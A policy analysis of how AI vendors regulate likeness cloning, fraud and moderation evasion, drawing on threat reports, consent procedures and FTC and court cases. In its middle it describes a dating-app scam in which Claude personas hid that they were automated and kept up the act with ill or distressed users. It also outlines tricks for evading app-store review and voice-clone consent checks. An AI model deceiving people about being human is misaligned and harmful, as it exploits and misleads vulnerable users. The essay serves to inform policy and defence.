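The firm probably can't leave this to the studio. A company is a provider if it has an AI system developed and runs it under its own name. The guidelines exempt a client that only commissions an advert and makes no decisions about how the agency uses AI, but the firm asked for the clone.

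The second case is a woman who wants an AI version of her late father's voice to read to her children. He can't consent now, and may never have considered the question. Under OpenAI's rule, the answer depends on whether the recording could confuse anyone, and the family knows the voice is artificial. The AI Act does not treat private, non-professional users as deployers, although the company that makes the app still has to mark its output. The request seems harmless as long as the voice stays in the family, but it would become a tool for fraud if she used it to phone his bank.

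Dead public figures are a harder case. Winsome Marketing reports that after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in 2025, Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate asked the company to block "disrespectful depictions" of him, and Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. Presumably none of the senders thought she would believe the videos were real. A rule that only prohibits misleading the audience would not cover this harm, so a studio should want the agreement of the family or estate as well as a label. Estates have some practical power even where the law is uncertain. The rapper Drake withdrew a song after a cease-and-desist letter from Tupac Shakur's estate, though it was unclear whether the song's AI component was unlawful.

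A clearly labelled satirical video of a politician should be acceptable to both Anthropic and OpenAI, with or without the politician's consent. Under European law, the maker of an "evidently" satirical work must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. This lighter rule doesn't apply if the audience could mistake the video for news.

When someone reposts a copy of a satirical video, a disclosure in the caption is easily lost, and people who see the copy get no warning. The Commission does not expect deployers to anticipate every repost beyond their foreseeable audience, but a disclosure in the picture or soundtrack will protect more viewers than one in a caption.

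The last case, the support agent called Emma, is the most common and probably the easiest. No major policy discussed here bans human names for bots. If Emma runs on Claude and talks to the public, the company needs a notice in the chat window or at the start of the session saying that Emma is an AI. It also has to keep Emma from claiming to be a person, so it would have to remove a backstory about ten years on the support team.

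The European Commission gives helpdesk chatbots as an example where users may think a human wrote the replies, so in the EU the company can't argue that everyone knows helpdesks use bots. The Commission also says that a profile picture of a person makes it less obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. Calling Emma an "assistant" isn't enough disclosure, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions or a general line that "services on this website use AI". Emma must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a customer asks. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for riskier subjects such as financial advice and complaints.

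The duty doesn't apply if a human employee called Emma uses AI to draft her replies but properly reviews and sends them herself. A company would struggle to rely on this exception if it paid someone to send four hundred replies an hour, which is too many to review properly.

### How voice and avatar companies check consent

A policy that depends on consent is only as reliable as the vendor's method of confirming that consent. The simplest method is a tick box where the customer declares a right to use the voice or face. Stronger methods require the person being imitated to take part.

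D-ID, which makes talking avatars, sets out its procedure in *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*:

1. The person records a consent statement through a webcam. D-ID doesn't accept uploaded files.
2. A passcode that changes each time appears on the screen, and the person reads it aloud with the statement.
3. Software transcribes the speech and compares it with the script, including the passcode.
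4. Face recognition compares the person in the consent video with the person in the avatar footage.
5. A third-party tool checks the voice.

The passcode helps show that someone made the recording for this purpose rather than reusing old footage. The face and voice checks help show that the speaker is the person the avatar will imitate.

HeyGen, a competitor, has a similar process. A customer uploads footage, and the person in it records a live statement of under 30 seconds by reading the supplied text exactly. HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* says that a customer can make an avatar of someone else, but that person must record their own consent, which they can do remotely by scanning a QR code with a phone. HeyGen then compares the facial geometry in the footage and the consent video. According to its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), it typically deletes the comparison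 data within minutes.

HeyGen makes an exception for Enterprise customers, who may upload the consent statement as a file. Large customers are easier to trace and have more to lose, so some trust is reasonable. But a file is weaker evidence that the person was present and willing, and large companies can also be careless about releases.

The studio still needs the signed release, because neither procedure establishes which uses of the avatar the person agreed to. HeyGen's video shows that the broadcaster agreed to the creation of an avatar, but not to its use in selling flats by telephone. D-ID saves the consent to the customer's account and allows its reuse for later avatars. This is convenient for a presenter who makes videos every week, but someone else may have thought they were agreeing to only one.

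According to its *Safety* page, ElevenLabs blocks cloning of the voices of celebrities and other high-risk people, and uses a technical check to verify anyone who wants to use its Professional Voice Cloning tool. An older version of the company's explanation calls the check voiceCAPTCHA and says it ensures that users of the high-fidelity tool can clone only their own voice. On that description, the broadcaster would have to make the clone because the studio could not.

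A blocklist can protect a president's voice without requiring anyone's consent, but it does little for a well-known local broadcaster, who is unlikely to be on it. It can also block satire, because a match with a listed voice doesn't show how the voice is being used. Live consent checks that require reading out a passcode don't work for the dead or for some people who have lost their speech to illness, although restoring the voices of people with speech loss is one of the uses that ElevenLabs promotes. To serve these groups, vendors need other evidence, such as old recordings together with proof of identity.

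OpenAI had to tighten its controls on Sora 2 after users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent and he took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement on protecting voices and likenesses, as reported in MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI promised to let people decide whether and how anyone could simulate them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

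By March 2026 OpenAI had described two routes for using a real person's likeness. People who created a "character" from their own appearance and voice could choose who used it and withdraw access later. Customers who uploaded a photo of somebody else only had to attest that the person consented. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to videos made from such photos and watermarked any that users shared. These measures are a sensible response to weaker evidence of consent, but customers still don't have to prove that the person agreed. The right to withdraw access goes further than a recorded statement because it lets people change their minds when they see what others have made.

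### Consumer Reports' test of voice cloning

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six free or cheap voice-cloning products with varying safeguards. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using publicly available audio. The results below come from Brookman's account and a report by NBC Miami.

| Product | Evidence of consent required | Result | Account needed only a name, an email address or both |
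|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer's declaration | Cloned easily | No |
| Speechify | Customer's declaration | Cloned easily | Yes |
| PlayHT | Customer's declaration | Cloned easily | Yes |
| Lovo | Customer's declaration | Cloned easily | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Researchers got past the check | No |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Safeguard "somewhat effective" | Yes |

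The last column matters because checking for consent does not establish who the user is. Descript had the best consent check of the six, but an impostor who got past it would have left little identifying information.

The test shows that these products allowed unauthorised cloning, but it did not measure how often customers did it. The sample of six products was small, and the study relied partly on companies' own answers to questions, which some never supplied, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. Neither limitation does much to weaken the finding that four vendors' products cloned the colleague's voice. ElevenLabs responded by listing its customer screening, voiceCAPTCHA and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update. All of these safeguards could have been in place when the researchers cloned the voice. The colleague was presumably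 not a public figure, and ElevenLabs applies voiceCAPTCHA to its high-fidelity tool, which the researchers may not have used.

Speechify had a script-reading prompt by July 2026, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the FTC and attorneys general, alleges that users can easily get round it. The testers report cloning the voices of a private person and a public figure, and reproducing the New Hampshire message in Biden's voice. These are an advocacy group's allegations in a document written to persuade. The complaint also contends that presenting an ineffective check as a real one is itself deceptive, because people reasonably assume that a company asking for a consent script will verify it. On that theory, a vendor with a poor safeguard could face a deception claim that it would have avoided by openly relying on a tick box.

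Brookman recommended that vendors require a unique spoken script, watermark their audio, offer a tool to detect it, and block phrases common in scams. He also wanted them to collect customers' payment card details. A card number would give investigators somewhere to start, though it wouldn't show whether the broadcaster had consented.

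## Systems built for fraud

A signed release allows the property firm to use the broadcaster's voice, but the flats may still not exist. If they don't, the sales bot is collecting deposits for nothing, and knowing that they spoke to an AI doesn't help the people who pay.

### What the fraud clauses cover

Fraud clauses usually cover preparing a fraud as well as carrying one out. Anthropic's policy prohibits scams, extortion and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other sensitive information). Phishing under the policy includes creating a website or domain that mimics a legitimate one, so a studio that uses Claude to copy a bank's login page for a scammer breaks the rule even before a victim enters a password.

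An equally broad rule on documents bars customers from creating, buying or selling fake identity papers, licences, currency or government documents, or false financial and employment records. A tenant who inflates a payslip to satisfy a letting agent breaks this rule even if they intend to pay the rent. A prop payslip for a film is presumably fine, but the fraud section has no exception for fiction like the one for impersonation.

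A separate entry bans developing or promoting deceptive products. If the slimming pills don't work, their seller could break this rule even with adverts that the social network accepted. Another entry bans abusive debt collection, which is wrong because the collector exploits the debtor, even if the debt is real. A different section, on deceptive campaigns, covers fake reviews and invented supporters.

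OpenAI's usage policy covers deceit and fraud in a single line. Its threat reports, including *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), add that the company prohibits using its tools' output for scams. This addition is useful because the output is often harmless in itself. A user can ask ChatGPT to translate "good morning, did you sleep well?" without breaking any rule, but sending the translation to a scam victim while posing as a fictitious girlfriend is prohibited.

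### The parts that honest businesses also use

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into three stages: contacting a stranger (the "ping"), stirring up excitement or fear (the "zing"), and extracting money (the "sting"). Sales departments follow similar steps, but provide a product or service in return. OpenAI compared one Cambodian scam's workflow to a cold-outreach sales programme.

Most of the individual requests behind a fraud look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, that could be part of ordinary work or of abuse. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many exchanges. Scam centres also ask for help with office tasks, such as desk plans, that no vendor could sensibly refuse. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), one centre in Myanmar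 used ChatGPT to organise schedules, manage its accounts and allocate desks and dormitory places.

A fact about the project usually reveals the fraud. Every fact in the last column below comes from an operation that Anthropic or OpenAI has described.

| Component | Honest use | Fact that points to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Customer support abroad | The person supposedly writing doesn't exist |
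| Bulk outreach | Advertising a law firm | The firm has no licence and its address isn't real |
| Written personas | Labelled AI companions | The persona must never admit to being automated |
| Payment page | Subscriptions and top-ups | Customers must pay more before they can withdraw their money |
| User analytics | Finding customers who may leave | The system tracks users who suspect they are talking to a bot |
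| Document design | Membership cards | The card claims membership of a real body that never issued it |

A studio can find most of these facts in the specification or by looking up the client in a public register. The model's developer mostly sees the requests in the second column. Anthropic had this problem with a Russian buyer sourcing goods for military customers. The buyer's requests for quotes and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane".

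One suspicious fact is rarely enough to show fraud, since developers of companion apps often want their characters to stay in role. The studio's best question is what customers will believe when they pay, and whether they would still pay if they knew how the product worked, because a client with an honest business can answer that in a sentence.

### The dating apps

A China-based app studio used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of about 500 per persona and at most about 94 per user.

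Users in the United States swiped through a feed where about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude and the rest were real people. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled by buying in-app coins, so the studio made money by keeping conversations going and didn't need to end them with a request for cash.

The studio recruited the real people by invitation, mainly to do what Claude could not, such as appear on a live video call or follow a user back on social media. A user who had spoken to one real person on video had good reason to trust the rest of the feed. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow, and let them cash out above a low threshold. Their chat was partly automated. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies, and tapping one stopped Claude from sending its own. The smaller model also scored faces for attractiveness and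 moderated photos and voices, while an image-editing model made the avatars.

The Claude personas ran without supervision. They had instructions never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software invented likes and profile visitors, and substituted pre-recorded "video" if no worker was free to take a call. It also kept a record of users who were growing suspicious that their matches were automated.

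The studio had also prepared for Apple's and Google's reviewers. One part of the interface was active only during store review. Different class names (labels inside the code) kept the stores' similarity checks from linking the apps, and the studio could use its own server to hide a browser that sent payments to outside processors.

Claude stayed in persona in virtually all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a small number of them, Claude's reasoning identified the harm but it still replied as the persona, including when users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic says this happened because the instructions read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible within any exchange.

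This is only partly convincing. Claude could not see the advertising or the coins, and an honest companion app might also tell its characters to stay in role. But an app that is open about its characters has less reason to make them dodge video calls, so the two instructions together should have raised some doubt. The replies to ill and distressed users are harder to excuse, because Claude could recognise the problem without knowing anything about the business, and sometimes did. Anthropic did not publish the size of its sample, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

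Anthropic banned the accounts and organisations it had linked to the studio, including throwaway accounts and those of employees. It notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and details of the review evasion, and published the operation's web domains and app names. The studio had obtained Claude through Chinese resellers that rotated its access. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't require anyone to recognise a romance scam.

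凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the studio's name, the users' ages and sex, how much they lost, or whether anyone had gone to the police. It also notes that no independent party has verified the findings. The message counts are probably sound, since Anthropic was counting traffic to its own model. The harm is much less certain, because the 25,000 figure counts people who chatted, and nobody has disclosed how many of them bought coins.

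Much of this system would be acceptable in an app that labelled its characters as AI. The studio would have had to remove the instruction to conceal the automation, the invented likes and visitors, the tracking of suspicious users and the tricks for passing store review, and it would then have had little need for the video callers.

### Scam work with an ordinary chatbot

The scam network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) had no product of its own. Its members very likely worked in or near Poipet, Cambodia, and used ChatGPT accounts much as an ordinary office might. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp and described the case on 31 July.

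The network ran several scams at once. Some members courted targets under false names and introduced them to fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered bogus bonuses from gambling sites, or posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes. ChatGPT translated and drafted their messages and produced images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. The forgeries clearly fall under any fraud clause, but it is again unclear whether the translations do.

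Users also wrote adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. They kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but it warned that people who conduct scams can be victims themselves. A person who typed a forbidden request, and whose account OpenAI closed, may therefore not have been free to refuse, which complicates the assumption in usage policies that such customers are dishonest.

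OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

In February 2026 OpenAI described "Date Bait", a fake dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. It was run, very likely from Cambodia, through a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose software called the model directly. One user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Paid adverts, targeted with words such as "golf" and "yachts", led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff then took over on Telegram and pushed victims through a series of paid "missions". The final and largest payment was the "kill", and ChatGPT helped write daily reports that listed each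 victim's estimated kill value.

The "False Witness" operation, from the same report, needed less software. Its operators invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to scams. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then asked for deposits and a 15% service fee. ChatGPT produced fake bar association cards for them, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere.

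Deception was part of the dating apps' design, so anyone who read the specification could have refused to build them. The scammers in Poipet opened accounts with a general tool instead of commissioning a system from a studio. Only the tool's vendor could have refused them, and it could see the least of what they were doing.

The two operations also depended on AI to different degrees. Scammers ran romance frauds long before chatbots, and without ChatGPT the Poipet network could have switched to another translation tool. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters in 2025 that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to KERO's *Evolution not revolution*. The dating apps, by contrast, relied on AI for most of their supposed members, and losing it would have stopped most conversations until the studio found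 a substitute.

Even so, people could have done Claude's job. If each worker sent one message every thirty seconds for eight hours without a break, the studio would have needed about 175 workers each day to match Claude's output. A large scam compound might have that many, so the main change is that a software company can now run a fraud of this size without recruiting and housing a workforce.

However, the number of people a scam reaches is a poor guide to the harm it does. A man who buys coins for a month may lose far less than one who pays a fake police fine. OpenAI found that many targets of an earlier task scam, which promised pay for trivial online jobs, were highly sceptical. It inferred that few had paid the scammers, though some did.

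### Do people use ChatGPT more to spot scams than to run them?

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. It said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and that it had seen the model help someone correctly identify each scam operation in the report.

The unit of measurement has changed each time the estimate has been repeated. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* puts "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month, and compares the number of people protecting themselves with the number of attempts by scammers. A recap on OpenAI's forum compares interactions with attempts and drops the words "up to", as did KERO. A pensioner may ask one question about a text message, while a scammer may spend all day translating, and the result depends greatly on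 whether that day counts as one attempt or three hundred uses. The case study that announced the estimate doesn't explain how OpenAI counted.

OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises, and scammers mostly make innocent-looking requests, which are the easiest to miss. If it misses many of them, the true ratio is lower than the published one. The published figures can't show whether the true ratio is still above one.

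The ratio also doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A check protects at most one person, and only if the answer is right and the person acts on it, while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to check. The FBI had warned that scams like False Witness target the elderly in particular. OpenAI cites a survey of 1,034 US adults in which 78% of older Americans were concerned about falling for a scam, but only 16% had used AI to help spot one, compared with 36% of all adults.

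By that estimate, millions of requests a month contain the text of a scam because someone wants to know whether to trust it. A filter that blocked every message about frozen accounts and unpaid fines would turn these people away but let through a scammer who only wanted a friendly greeting translated.

### When US law holds a toolmaker liable

A vendor that refuses a fraudulent customer may be protecting itself as well as the public. In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and courts have long held that a company can break it by supplying others with the means to mislead. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, issued in the case of the writing tool Rytr, describes three situations in which this may apply:

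- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the same law.

The FTC wrote that there were "at least" three, so the list may be incomplete. The Rytr dispute was about how much a toolmaker has to do or know before it fits one of them.

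Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that turned a few words from a customer into any number of detailed, genuine-sounding testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against the company. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, it was one of five AI cases announced together, and three of the others were against business-opportunity schemes that claimed to use AI to help people earn money. Rytr, by contrast, was accused of helping its customers deceive other people.

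The complaint had two legal theories: that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive, and that the service was unfair in itself because it was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", as quoted by CFO Dive. The best evidence was the volume of reviews, since the FTC alleged that certain customers had produced tens of thousands, in some cases within one month, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC barred it from selling any review or testimonial generator for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

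Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who argued that the theory would equally condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and anything else someone might use for a false advert. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The agency acted under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required a review of past FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

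The FTC now found that Rytr fitted none of the three situations. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive marketing material. The feature was not inherently deceptive, because a customer could use it honestly by treating the result as a first draft and editing it. The complaint also did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews unlawfully, and it did not even allege that anyone had published one.

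The FTC also rejected the unfairness theory. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC found that the complaint showed no likely injury and left out the tool's benefits.

The 2025 decision is persuasive about the product. A satisfied customer who writes badly might well want a draft review, and the law would be unworkable if one possible dishonest use made a tool illegal. The decision is less persuasive about what the company knew. Hardly anyone has honest opinions about tens of thousands of purchases in a month, so a company that can see an account generating that many reviews has at least a reason to ask questions. The FTC answered that the complaint had not connected the volume to any actual deception. Investigators could fill that gap in the evidence in another case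 by finding the published reviews.

Neither decision is a secure precedent. Rytr consented to both the original order and its removal, so no court ruled on either legal theory. Ferguson and one colleague, both Republicans and the only sitting members of a five-seat commission, made the 2025 decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). A later commission could return to the 2024 view.

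Ferguson's defence of pencils would not have helped the dating-app studio, which ran the deception itself, and it would do little for a contractor the studio had hired. If the contractor wrote the false profiles, it supplied deceptive material. Software that invents likes from people who don't exist is hard to describe as anything but inherently deceptive. A contractor that had read the instruction never to disclose automation, and knew that the apps claimed to be fully human, would struggle to deny knowing what the studio was doing.

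Developers of general models face much less legal risk, because their products have many honest uses and they seldom know a customer's plans. That changes once their own investigators find a fraud. A developer that kept serving the studio after reading its prompts and advertising would have had reason to know about the fraud. This gives vendors a legal motive to ban the fraudsters they find, but it may also give them a motive to search less thoroughly. The phrase "reason to know" is meant partly to stop companies from profiting by ignoring signs of fraud.

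## Tools for getting past content moderation

If a social network rejects adverts for slimming pills, a tool that keeps rewording them until one gets through defeats that decision, whether or not the pills work. This is moderation evasion, which can also involve accounts and whole apps.

### What evasion conceals

According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, automated classifiers on social media determine which posts stay up, which come down and which go to a human reviewer. The classifiers rely entirely on observable signals, such as the wording of a post or the behaviour of an account, and evasion makes those signals misleading.

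A network of fake accounts makes a few people's opinion look popular by hiding that one operator runs them all. Rewriting disguises a message that the platform has already rejected. Developers can also show an app store's reviewers a harmless version of an app, as the dating-app studio did. Seeding targets search engines and chatbots. A company sets up seemingly unconnected websites that all praise its product, and an AI system treats them as independent sources.

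Few usage policies name moderation evasion as a category. Vendors have to rely on clauses written for something broader or narrower.

| Form | What it conceals | Anthropic's closest clause | OpenAI's closest clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-account network | One operator runs many accounts | Deceptive campaigns | Deceit or spam |
| Rewriting banned content | The platform has already rejected the message | Circumventing other platforms' guardrails | Deceit or spam, if either fits |
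| App with a hidden function | What the app really does | Circumventing other platforms' guardrails | Deceit |
| Seeded sources | Apparently independent sites have a common source | Deceptive campaigns | Deceit |

Rewriting is the hardest form of moderation evasion for OpenAI to deal with. If the pills work and the seller posts one advert at a time, the result is hardly fraud or spam. OpenAI could still call it deceit because the seller misleads the network, even if not the customers, but that argument isn't in the policy. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes, none of which concerns other platforms' rules.

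Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns is about who is speaking, so even accurate messages can violate it. Reviews from a hundred invented customers mislead people about "how widely a view is held", even if they describe the pills accurately. The section also forbids Anthropic's customers from concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion. Its rule on seeding covers content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence", so it allows ordinary search marketing. The seller can publish twenty articles about the pills under the company's own name, but not on twenty sites posing as unaffiliated reviewers.

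Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of prohibited uses of software agents, including running multiple accounts to "evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards", generating artificial likes and comments, and reporting people or content in bulk. The pill seller would break the rule on bulk reporting by having an agent file mass complaints about a competitor, even without evading a filter.

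Synthesia, which makes AI avatars, has a heading for "Inauthentic Behaviour". Its *Platform Integrity* bars videos that teach people how to impersonate others, on Synthesia or elsewhere, but allows material that educates staff about the problem.

Platforms also impose rules on toolmakers directly. X's *Platform usage guidelines* require developers who use its programming interface to ensure that their services do not break its rules on manipulation and spam or enable others to break them. A studio that built a fake-account tool for X could therefore breach its agreement with the platform as well as its model supplier's policy.

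### Another company's terms as the vendor's rule

Anthropic's ban on circumventing the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" is the clause that most clearly covers the pill seller's tool. Anthropic's June 2024 policy had no equivalent. "Guardrails" plainly includes an advert filter, but "terms" is much wider because it covers anything in another company's contract, including rules that have little to do with preventing harm.

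Blotato (2026), which sells a social media interface to developers, compared platforms' written rules on automation as they stood on 8 October 2026. X forbids automated likes. LinkedIn's developer terms forbid using its interfaces to automate posting, but don't define the term. A studio that used Claude to write a tool for scheduling a bakery's LinkedIn posts might therefore break Anthropic's policy, even though the posts are honest and the bakery owns the account.

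A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how far the clause could extend beyond the law. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its website, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's browser assistant shops inside customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws, alleging that the assistant did this without identifying itself. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

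On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, had gained access. The result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contacted the website directly. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it left breach-of-contract claims open. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects future disputes to centre on contract terms.

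A customer who built the same assistant with Claude could therefore comply with anti-hacking law and still break Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic can suspend a customer on suspicion, so Amazon wouldn't have to win a lawsuit first. Amazon could also change what Anthropic's customers may do by rewriting its own terms, without Anthropic having to announce anything.

The clause can also be read more narrowly, since "circumvent" suggests dodging a rule, not just breaking one, and the clause appears under a heading about fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices. Read this way, it allows the bakery's scheduling tool but not an assistant that hides from a shop that it is software. This reading is more sensible, and Anthropic probably has little interest in enforcing the clause against bakeries. But the wording doesn't require this reading, so a studio that wants certainty should ask the platform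 for written permission.

### Early limits on automated posting

Vendors used to rely on blunter rules, such as OpenAI's 2021 exclusion of tweet and Instagram generators. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company first worried about long misleading articles and capped the length of outputs, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. It also found kinds of misuse that had featured less in its early risk assessments, such as spam for "dubious medical products".

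OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required people posting their own outputs to review each one by hand, attribute it to themselves or their company, and label it clearly as AI-generated.

The Israeli developer AI21's *Responsible use* prohibited automatically posting generated content to any public website or platform where more than 100 people might see it. A customer could build a bot for a seven-person Slack channel, but could not build a Twitter bot unless a person checked every tweet. A customer service bot could talk to any number of people, as long as it spoke to each one separately. Klyman found that four other developers (BigCode, BigScience, Cohere and Databricks) also prohibited automated posting as of April 2024. The American research institute Ai2 lists it among "unsafe unsupervised uses" in its *Responsible use guidelines*.

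These rules are easy to apply because the vendor only has to check whether a person approved each post, not prove what the customer intended. But automation is a poor proxy for deception. AI21's limit ruled out a bot that tweets tide tables, but not a team of people approving posts from invented supporters. The limit would also fit badly with current products, since vendors now sell agents that act on websites with little supervision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies have no audience limit and focus on deception, which is fairer to honest customers but harder to check.

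### A fake-account campaign about data centres

OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes a campaign linked to the People's Republic of China (PRC) that relied on people as well as software. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it called "Data Center Bandwagon". It believes the operators were a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

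The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked mostly for short English comments and images arguing that data centres and AI were raising electricity costs for ordinary Americans. One request was for comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting in a real regional newspaper. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and for help with internal work reports. One report discussed how to build credible Facebook personas and keep the platform from detecting coordination between accounts.

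Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the comments and images alongside links to real news stories. The operators also targeted Chinese people abroad and posed as immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States. When the operators asked for insults about the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

OpenAI found little authentic engagement with the campaign and no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. The same report covers a second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", which criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI rated it Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider audience.

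Many of the comments about electricity could have come from sincere Americans, and OpenAI accepts that the operators were exploiting existing concerns. The violation was the use of false identities. A filter that blocked complaints about data centres would also have silenced honest critics and suited OpenAI, which depends on data centres. Because of that interest, the report's political framing deserves some caution. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of accounts or posts, so outsiders can't judge the size of the campaign. Its finding of low engagement is more convincing, because a company warning about a threat has little reason to play it down.

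The work reports exposed the operators more clearly than the comments did. If a studio had been asked only for the login software, the request would have looked like one any social media agency might make, so the studio would have needed to ask who owned the accounts and whether the people named on them existed.

Platforms can catch some of this without a vendor's help. X appears to have independently suspended a group of accounts that OpenAI linked to "Tech and Tariffs".

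### Testing and studying a platform's filters

Suppose the social network hires the studio to reword banned adverts so that it can see which versions its filter misses. The software might be almost identical to what the pill seller wanted, but the platform has ordered the test, so the studio is not circumventing anything. OpenAI prohibits only "unsolicited safety testing", so it should allow a test the network has requested. Anthropic's exemptions for authorised security research don't extend to its clause on other platforms, so the studio has to rely on the ordinary meaning of "circumvent". The studio should get the authorisation in writing and agree not to reuse the tool for advertisers.

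Independent researchers often have no authorisation to test a platform's moderation, and may not want to ask for it, because a company that knows about a test can prepare for it. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) built an automated system that turned media references to the candidates into prompts. They sent these to three prominent image generators every week for the last three months of the campaign, and found that the companies took fundamentally different approaches to moderation. Their method required them to repeatedly request images that a platform might block, which can look much like evasion to the platform.

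Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so researchers who test safeguards risk losing their accounts. The Amazon ruling gives some protection against anti-hacking claims. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, an institute lawyer welcomed the ruling as a win for independent journalism and research on platforms. But a researcher who breaks a platform's terms to study it could still lose access to Claude, even with a good defence in court.

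Researchers want to measure what a filter blocks and publish the results, while the pill seller wants the adverts to stay up. A vendor could exempt work whose purpose is measurement, as long as the researcher doesn't leave banned material where the public will see it. Of the two companies, only OpenAI has a policy that provides for this exception.

### Censorship and the people who avoid it

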